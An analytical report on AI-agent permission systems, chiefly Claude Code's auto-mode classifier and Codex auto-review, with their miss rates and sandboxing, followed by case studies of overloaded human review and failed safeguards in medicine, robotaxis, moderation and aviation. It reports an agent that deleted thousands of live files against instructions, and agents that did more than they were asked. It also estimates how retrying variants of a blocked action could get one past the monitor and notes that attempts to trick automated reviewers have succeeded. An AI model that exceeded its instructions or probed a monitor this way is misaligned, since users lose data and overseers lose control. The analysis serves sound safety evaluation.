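Claude Code's automatic approval, which Anthropic calls auto mode, starts with fixed rules. Some are built in, such as the rule that lets the agent read and search project files without review. Users and administrators can add others that allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, including the Python rules described above, so the commands those rules allowed go to the later layers.

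Fixed rules are predictable but crude. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code in ordinary language and estimated that the built-in rules could enforce at most about 17% of them. The true share is probably well below that, because the software used for the estimate overestimated what the rules could enforce. A typical instruction they can't enforce is "Never commit secrets", because a rule can match the name of a command or file but can't check what the file contains.

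Most edits to files inside the project folder also go through without review. Anthropic reasons that developers keep their projects under version control, which records earlier versions, so they can inspect the changes later and undo them. This saves a lot of checking, but it depends on the earlier versions surviving.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes how a developer asked Claude Code to repair some software using copies of the files and to leave the live files alone. The test folder contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up the test folder, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also deleted the version history, which was stored on the same computer, so a company relying on version control should keep a copy of that history where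 the agent can't delete it. TechRadar doesn't report which permission mode the developer was using, so the case isn't evidence against auto mode in particular.

Everything else, including most shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to the two-stage classifier. Both stages work from the same information.

In the original design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. To keep the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations and the material it had read. When Anthropic added these back in a test, the classifier did worse on overreaching actions. But without them, if the agent proposes to cancel a particular job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job or made it up.

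When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Most blocks therefore take up none of the user's attention. Permission prompts return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

This is an odd way to choose cases for a person, because it selects sessions in which the classifier keeps blocking actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, so the user will mostly be reviewing false alarms. A dangerous action that the classifier approves with high confidence doesn't count towards either limit. Retrying also gives an agent more than one chance to get a dangerous action approved. If the agent answered each block with another version of the action, and each version had an independent 17% chance of approval, at least one of three attempts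 would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block and the classifier would probably judge similar attempts the same way.

### The error rates as a cascade

According to the rates Anthropic published in March 2026, the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% and raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. These rates imply that it upheld about 5% of the first stage's false alarms and 89% of its correct alarms, almost exactly the rates assumed for the second check in the invented company's cascade.

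Suppose, as in that example, that 100,000 actions reach the classifier and 100 of them are dangerous.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8,492 | 93 | 7 |
| Both stages | 400 | 83 | 17 |

The second stage removes about 8,100 false alarms and lets about 10 more dangerous actions through. At the invented costs of $10 per review and $10,000 per harmful action, having a person review everything the second stage cleared would save only slightly more than it cost. If each harmful action cost $100,000, as one on a company's live systems might, the reviews would save more than ten times what they cost.

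The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, about 9 of which were missed, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. The table's 17 dangerous actions could therefore be as few as 8 or as many as 30. Anthropic would need about 600 such actions to estimate the rate to within three percentage points.

The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, since 3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. Perhaps Anthropic averaged several runs. The second stage cleared 5 or 6 of the 48 or 49 dangerous actions it received, which is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 25%.

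The way the cases were chosen adds uncertainty that no confidence interval covers. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Actions that nobody noticed couldn't enter the set, and those may be the hardest to catch. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, so 6.6% is probably optimistic.

A much more precise figure, though from artificial cases, is that the two stages together missed 5.7% of 1,000 attempts to send data where it shouldn't go. In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 11% of the planted commands. The miss rate clearly depends on the kind of danger, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since March, so none of these numbers is the overall miss rate of the current product.

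The false-alarm rate is better established, because it is based on 40 false alarms in 10,000 real actions (0.4%). At that rate, if 26 harmless actions reach the classifier in a session, there's a 10% chance that it will block at least one of them. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. Those blocks could all be false alarms, all be correct, or be a mixture.

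### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual and automatic approval in production. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

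Users chose their own mode during those months, and they may have chosen it according to the risk. Anthropic had advised people to keep reviewing actions on high-stakes infrastructure themselves. Users who followed that advice would have used manual approval for the work in which a mistake counts as a 7. Serious harm could then be more common in manual sessions even if the two methods were equally good at preventing it.

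The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63, all of which the safety software flags. If the software flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked command makes a session look suspicious, the rate is 2.4%. Those rates match Anthropic's result exactly. Other biases could make auto mode look less safe than it is. For instance, its sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more opportunities to do harm in each one.

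As research on AI judges would predict, the model used as the grader may share the classifier's typical mistake of reading too much consent into the user's words. If it does, it will record the resulting harm as something the user requested and won't count it. Harm would then be undercounted more in auto mode than under manual approval, because auto mode lets through the actions that a model misreads this way. A sample of sessions graded by people would show whether this happened, but Anthropic's article doesn't mention one.

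It doesn't give the number of sessions either. A gap between 63 and 24 would be very unlikely to arise by chance if each mode had 1,000 flagged sessions, but with 100 in each, the gap would be between 6 and 2, which could easily be luck.

The comparison is some evidence that serious harm didn't rise sharply when software took over the approvals. It's much weaker evidence that auto mode cut such harm by more than half. Anthropic could have gathered better evidence when it changed the default in August, by switching a random half of its users first and counting serious incidents across all their sessions.

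### The case for sandboxes

Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a substitute for careful review. In its March account, it concedes that switching is "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action. In the August announcement, it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and it repeats the warning for sensitive operations generally in the current documentation. A user can keep auto mode on and require a prompt for particular commands, such as one that releases new software to customers. If someone remembers to write the rule, this is a much better use of a reviewer than asking about everything.

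The day after the August announcement, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he pointed to the classifier's 11% miss rate in the tester experiment and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause serious harm. Both companies and outside researchers have tried to trick these automated reviewers into approving harmful actions, and some attempts have succeeded. Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?* describes one that succeeded against auto mode in August 2026.

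A *sandbox* uses the operating system to restrict which files an agent's commands can change and which network addresses they can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox needs both restrictions, because an agent with free access to the network could send private files elsewhere, and one with free access to the computer's files could break out of the sandbox. The agent can work within these limits without asking for permission. Anthropic found that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use, before any classifier was involved.

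A sandbox also fails for different reasons from a classifier. It doesn't interpret the user's words, so it can't misread "clean up the PR". If it forbids changes to a folder, the folder is safe whether the agent misunderstood, made a mistake or followed somebody else's instructions. The restriction also doesn't weaken late in a long session. This kind of difference is an advantage under Littlewood and Miller's theory, and Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

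But a sandbox can't distinguish wanted from unwanted actions inside its boundary. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. Someone also has to configure the boundary, and each new tool or network address makes a gap in it. In Anthropic's experience, the standard operating-system components held up, but the parts it built itself had flaws. Shortcuts like the junctions in the TechRadar case need particular care, because the software has to check where they lead before deciding whether the agent may write there. A sandbox that did this correctly and allowed changes only in the test folder should have protected the developer's files.

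The right mixture also depends on who would otherwise do the reviewing. Developers can often read a shell command, but most users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can't. Anthropic therefore runs the agent's commands in a separate virtual machine with access only to the folders the user selects. Asking an accountant to approve a line of shell code would not provide a real check.

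### Automatic review in Codex

In OpenAI's Codex, the agent works in a sandbox where it can normally read files, edit those in permitted folders and run local commands without approval. It has to ask only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an automated option that keeps the same boundary but has a separate AI agent answer these requests instead of a person.

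Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have been interrupted 720 times instead of 3. The sandbox accounted for most of this reduction, since it removed 93% of the actions from review before the second AI agent read anything.

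The reviewer approved 99% of the requests it received, more than the 97% that Anthropic took as a sign of reflexive clicking. But it denied 90.3% of the overreaching actions in artificial test cases. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, in software or people, unless someone also measures how many dangerous requests get through. If all 7 denials were correct and the reviewer also caught 90.3% of real dangerous actions, it would have missed about one among the 713 actions it approved. Real cases may be harder than artificial ones, and this estimate excludes the 9,280 unreviewed actions.

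OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It sees the agent's visible messages and the results of its earlier actions, though not its hidden reasoning, and it has read-only access to look things up. The extra information should help the reviewer interpret unusual requests, but it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's account of events, which Anthropic deliberately withheld from its classifier. Each company measured overreach on its own cases, so their results don't show which choice is better.

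Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse if policy forbids it. Such an override is much narrower than a standing rule that allows every command beginning with "python". In its documentation, OpenAI also recommends adjusting the sandbox if too many routine actions need review. It warns that automatic review guarantees nothing and covers only actions for which the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary.

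### Where the defaults stand now

Auto mode has spread beyond the plans that received it in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November 2026, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Manual approval is still the starting mode in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law, and in runs that a script launches with no user present. In those unattended runs, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the company has arranged another way to grant it.

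A company can turn on auto mode for unattended runs, but then nobody is there to review repeated blocks. In March, Anthropic's system ended the run when this happened. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working without taking the blocked action, so the cascade lacks its last stage unless the company adds one.

Automatic review is optional in Codex. A version released in August 2026 let users turn it on with a single option at startup (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). Later that month, OpenAI retired a policy that had asked for approval of every command that changed anything, even commands the sandbox already restricted (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*).

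Many teams still rely on a person to read finished code before merging it. At Adobe and Nuro, engineers receive completed pull requests from agents that ran in auto mode. Software has begun to take over that review too. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can authorise its AI reviewer to approve changes, although the feature is off by default. Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent by default from merging a pull request that no human has approved. A team that enabled GitHub's feature and waived that block could release an agent's work without anyone having read either the commands or the code.

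## Records of alarms and review queues that outgrow their staff

Automated checks cost little to run, but they can create work for people faster than an organisation can hire staff to do it. Software companies, hospitals, driverless taxi services and social media platforms have had this problem. Their operating records show where the work piles up and how well the remedies have worked.

### More code than people can read

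*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where about a third of code changes now get no human review. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44.

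The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company handled the extra load mainly with AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%.

These percentages don't show all of the change because the total number of pull requests was growing. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026, which implies roughly the following numbers.

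| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or discussed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more code than before, but the amount of code that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. Comments are only a rough measure of how closely people review, because a reviewer can read carefully, find nothing wrong, and approve without commenting. Still, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

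Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, 90% of the pull requests that received written human comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped this slower review. A manager watching only the overall figure would have thought the reviewers had caught up.

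The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning they undid earlier ones, did not rise. This is good evidence that the company's software didn't suddenly start breaking. But the share of reverts doesn't reflect faults that nobody has noticed, faults that were repaired instead of undone, or code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Fewer people were also reading the code, so fewer could notice its faults.

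Bug fixes are another possible sign of trouble. He and colleagues estimated that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. They couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code after an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also more likely to open a new feature there, by almost the same margin, which suggests that the extra fixes came more from busy developers than from faulty code.

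He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Late in the study, the company had begun letting software approve some changes by itself.

### Warnings that doctors override

When a doctor enters a prescription, software in many hospitals and clinics checks it against the patient's records and warns of possible problems, such as a drug that could harm weak kidneys. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, note that many studies have found frequent overrides, leading people to question whether the warnings are useful.

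An override rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney warnings over three years. The researchers checked the medical records behind 289 of these overrides and judged only 29.4% appropriate. If that sample was typical, prescribers wrongly dismissed about 55% of all the kidney warnings.

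*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that software raised 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders, about one for every ten orders. The researchers reviewed 382 of the alerts and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. Doctors had overridden 200 of the 382, and at least 172 of those 200 alerts (86%) were irrelevant.

Doctors had not overridden the other 182 alerts, but at least 154 of those were also irrelevant, and some may have led a doctor to change a good prescription. The 7.3% figure doesn't apply to all of the software's alerts, because the researchers chose 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting those alerts to be less relevant.

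If a hospital reduced warnings by switching off the ones doctors overrode most often, it might lose the kidney warnings, most of which deserved attention. Even if it removed only the warnings for the 20 medications whose warnings were mostly irrelevant, about one in every 14 removed would be relevant.

Neither study involved switching off warnings, so neither shows whether doctors would pay more attention to those that remained. The experiments on rare targets give some reason to expect that they would, since a larger share of the remaining warnings would be real.

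A more precise remedy starts with finding out why doctors were right to override warnings. For the kidney warnings, most of the appropriate overrides occurred when a patient's kidney function had dipped temporarily or was fluctuating around the limit for a drug. Software that used several earlier test results could hold back some of those warnings and leave the others in place. A hospital would need to check the held-back cases, because a dip that looks temporary may be the start of a lasting decline.

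### Cars that ask for help at the same time

Driverless taxis have no one on board to take over, but they can get advice through *remote assistance*. When the driving software has low confidence about what to do, it sends a question to a staff member elsewhere, and it can accept or reject the answer. At Waymo, the largest American operator, staff respond to questions but don't continuously monitor the cars.

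According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, although not all the cars would have been on the road at once. Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so there were less than two minutes of an assistant's time per ride.

No one outside the company knows how much of that time the cars need. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven driverless vehicle companies how often their staff intervene, and all seven refused to say.

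The ratio may also have changed since February. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put the fleet at about 4,000 in October. If Waymo grows to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, as it reportedly plans, and keeps the February ratio, it will need about 470 assistants on duty.

One person can serve dozens of cars because the cars rarely need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many cars needed help at the same time. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a person to confirm that the car can go. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that requests rose far above their usual level starting at about 5 p.m. Cars waiting at intersections for answers added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service just before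 6 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If the crossings had been spread evenly over those 11 hours and each had taken a minute of an assistant's time, 11 assistants could have handled them all. So the requests must have come in bursts, taken much longer than a minute, or competed with calls from cars that were already stuck. Waymo's account to the commission omits both the number of requests and the number of assistants working, so outsiders can't tell how large a surge overwhelmed them.

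Some of the work then fell to the city. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. At a later hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on emergency workers to move its disabled cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

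A smaller version of this happens every week. Remote staff who can't wake a sleeping robotaxi passenger through the car's speakers often have to call 911. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports that Austin received 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% led to a hospital trip.

Calling is reasonable if nobody can tell whether the passenger is breathing. But the city pays for the ambulance crew's time, so the company has little financial reason to reduce false alarms. Under the cost rule from earlier, a company that doesn't pay for reviews will request too many.

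Waymo's main response to the power cut was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Staff can now mark a whole region as having a blackout, so one decision replaces many separate answers. An internal alert also warns them when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that a Waymo manager told the San Francisco hearing the company could bring in more remote assistants as demand rose, but its representatives did not say how many. Extra staff might not have been enough. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on internet law, points out that some of the stranded cars were blocking each other, so assistants who deal with each car separately may struggle to clear a jam.

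Another approach is to design the system to stay safe when no one answers its requests. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered will do something safe, such as pull off the freeway. A long queue then delays trucks but shouldn't endanger anyone. This is harder in a city, where there may be nowhere to pull over.

A remedy for blackouts doesn't cover other emergencies either. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after cars stopped on flooded streets and blocked intersections (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). In May, the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. The cars must avoid water that would endanger passengers without stopping so readily that they block the street.

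### Appeals against moderation decisions

Social media platforms use software to find and remove posts that break the law or the platforms' own rules, because people can't read everything that users publish. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users appeal these decisions, first to the platform and then to an independent body. It also requires platforms to publish figures on their use of automation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate.

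Until recently, each platform used its own reporting format. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), for example, has separate files for automated moderation, appeals and staffing. The common format should make it easier to compare how much platforms automate with how many people they employ.

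Since the law took effect, users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. That is about 50 million reversals. The 30% isn't the software's error rate, because the total may include decisions by human moderators, and people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

Suppose users appeal 1% of a platform's removals and the platform reverses 30% of those. The platform then knows that at least 0.3% of its removals were wrong, but it doesn't know how many of the 99% that weren't appealed were also wrong. If it divided its reversals by all its removals, it would report an error rate of 0.3%, which might be far too low.

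Appeals also provide little information about harmful posts that stay online, because a post's author won't complain that it is still there. Someone else has to notice it, report it and then challenge the platform's refusal to remove it. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, accepts such disputes. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube from April 2025 to March 2026. During that year, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes of all kinds. According to Euronews (2026), it reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and disagreed with the platform in 70% of them.

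These cases are evidence of about 980 misses, but they can't be used to estimate a miss rate. People who pursue a dispute this far have probably picked clear examples, and nobody knows how many hateful posts went unreported. The figures also don't distinguish posts that software passed from posts that a human moderator decided to keep.

The independent reviewers are short of time, and they also lack information that more reviewers wouldn't supply. Appeals Centre Europe reports that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms don't provide the content it needs to judge the case.

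Opening a channel for complaints about missed posts can also bring in many irrelevant messages. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* gives figures for appeals against decisions not to act on a report. Of 153 submissions, 144 weren't about an earlier decision, and only one of the remaining nine succeeded. A platform that receives many such messages needs a quick way to sort them before a person reads them, so it again has to decide what deserves its reviewers' limited attention.

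### Who measures what the software let through

Each of these fields keeps good records of the cases that reached a person, but much weaker records of what the software let through.

| Field | Where work piled up | Remedy tried or proposed | Evidence of missed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Reviewers who write comments | AI reviewers and automatic approval | Reverts and later bug fixes |
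| Medication warnings | Doctors writing prescriptions | Fewer or more precise warnings | None from orders without a warning |
| Driverless taxis | Remote assistants, then emergency services | Regional blackout marking, flexible staffing, pausing service | Accidents, recalls and official investigations |
| Social media | Platform appeals and independent reviewers | Two levels of appeal | Posts that users noticed and challenged |

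The best outside evidence is about driverless taxis, because other road users can see what the cars do. According to the Los Angeles Times, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told companies in July 2026 that some cars had driven through emergency scenes, failed to respond to flares and obstructed ambulances. These cars may not have detected that they needed help, in which case a count of their requests to remote staff wouldn't reveal the problem.

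Investigations can also uncover mistakes by remote assistants. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although all seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

Both medication studies reviewed only cases in which the software had raised a warning. In the study with 374,133 orders, it raised none for about nine in ten. If a drug from one of those orders made a patient ill, the doctor might easily blame the original disease. To estimate how often the software misses a harmful order, a hospital could ask pharmacists to check a random sample of orders that raised no warning.

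Random audits would help in the other fields too, since none of these published figures comes from a random sample of what the software passed. The software company could ask experienced developers to review 100 randomly chosen changes a month from those that only AI had approved. That sample would be too small to find very rare faults, but it would show whether these changes are about as good as the ones people read.

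### What changed at the same time

Even a complete record can't show what caused an improvement if everything in the organisation was changing at once. In a study by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests per active developer rose by 109%. But when the researchers compared developers who used AI with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate of the increase linked to AI use was only 46%. Some of the rest came from changes that affected everyone.

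They also tested for the effect of an imaginary AI model release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and output appeared to rise as much as it had after the real releases. If the company had introduced a new automated check that month, its managers could easily have credited the check for the increase.

He and colleagues had no similar comparison for the company-wide changes in review, so the flat revert rate can't show how many faults people would have caught if they had kept reviewing as thoroughly. The company could test this by randomly choosing half of the changes that software is ready to approve, having a person review those too, and counting the faults found in each half over the next year.

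Forty prescribers each received more than 20 kidney warnings in three years and overrode 90.5% of them, while the 544 who received fewer had an average override rate of 70%. Fatigue from frequent warnings could explain the difference, though 20 warnings in three years isn't many. Prescribers who see more patients with kidney disease may instead have better reasons to override. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning some prescribers to receive fewer warnings and comparing how the two groups respond to the important ones.

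Changes in appeal figures are just as hard to interpret. If platforms reversed 20% of appealed decisions next year instead of 30%, the drop could mean that their moderation had improved, that they had become stricter about appeals, or that more people with weak cases had appealed.

Waymo could test its remedy by replaying its records from the 20 December blackout through the new software and counting how many cars would still have sent requests for help. It can't arrange a second blackout as a test, and the next real one will differ in size and timing.

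## Accident investigations where the last safeguard failed

Operating records show how often people step in, but rarely why a check failed in a particular case. Accident investigators can often find out because they can recover second-by-second data, question the people involved and demand internal documents. Their findings on a self-driving test car, an airliner, a radiotherapy machine and a government debt scheme show what happened to the other checks before the last one failed.

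### A test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo with a factory system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react, but this system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brakes could not choose between competing commands.

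Uber's software detected the woman but never classified her as a pedestrian, labelling her instead as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. When it finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause because a false alarm could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The company expected the operator in the driver's seat to take over if the danger was real, but no alert sounded when the pause began.

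She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it.

| Seconds before impact | What happened | What Volvo's system did in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down | – |
| 5.6 | Uber's software detected the woman | – |
| 2.5 | – | Sounded a warning |
| 1.4 | – | Applied the brakes |
| 1.2 | Uber's software predicted a collision and began its pause | – |
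| 1 | The operator looked up | – |
| 0.2 | Uber's software sounded an alert | – |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer | – |

Volvo ran this simulation with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at just over 43 mph, the top speed at which the system could brake for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, re-created the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal. Leaving the factory system on would probably have saved the woman's life.

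Volvo's braking system would have helped because it was separate from Uber's software. Uber's alert came from the same software that had misinterpreted its sensor data, so the operator was warned almost at the moment of impact. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority. Nine months after the crash, Uber was testing with both systems on.

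Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while another recorded events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet that made recording easier, gave both jobs to one operator and used the change to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a second person who might have noticed the danger, or at least noticed that the operator was using a phone.

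The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about *automation complacency*, which means monitoring an automated system poorly, usually because it seldom fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. After reviewing the research, the NTSB concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures and more likely to become complacent as it improves.

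Complacency may not be the whole explanation, since streaming a show is a deliberate breach of the rules. Uber had reason to expect such breaches. In less than a year, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though supervisors seldom looked at footage from the in-car cameras, and usually only after someone reported a problem. In the three minutes before the crash, this operator looked down 23 times. A supervisor who watched a few randomly chosen minutes of her trip would probably have noticed. Uber later installed a camera that chimes and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

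### One sensor and several alarms

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to lift the nose when the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which countered this by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. Two sensors measured the angle, and a high reading from either could trigger MCAS. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

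On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered it until the last few times. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor wrongly read about 59 degrees higher than the right. The pilots apparently used the switches that disconnect the tail's motor, but the nose was still heavy and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before the crash, the motor was evidently reconnected, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

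The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) criticises Boeing's assumption that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail, act immediately and need no exceptional skill. American aviation regulators allowed such assumptions. Boeing tested them in a simulator by making the tail move as MCAS would move it, but didn't simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this. A faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline pilots therefore had several problems to diagnose at once, while Boeing's test pilots had only one.

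The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't properly considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers assess each fault together with every alert it could produce, and that cockpits show pilots which action is most urgent. The NTSB published this criticism while other countries were still investigating the crashes. It relied on preliminary information, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that it didn't analyse the pilots' actions.

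The false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also triggered alerts that made MCAS harder for the pilots to diagnose. This is a common-cause failure in which one of the checks is a person. Multiplying the chance of a sensor fault by the chance that pilots fail to correct an ordinary tail problem would therefore understate the risk.

Both sensors were already on board, so MCAS could have compared them and switched itself off when they disagreed by 20 or 59 degrees. The aircraft already compared left and right airspeed and altitude readings to produce its alerts. Comparing two sensors can't identify which one is wrong, so pilots would have lost the help of MCAS whenever either failed. That loss would probably have mattered little, because they would rarely need MCAS on the same flight as a sensor fault.

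Boeing's expectation had some basis, too. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew handled the same fault in the same aircraft. The captain disconnected the tail's motor, reconnected it, and disconnected it for good when the problem returned. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the alerts, but the aircraft took off again with the left sensor still reading about 20 degrees too high, and the next crew faced the same failure.

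### Interlocks made of software

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. In six known cases between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). Leveson cautions in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information is available about how the manufacturer developed and tested the software.

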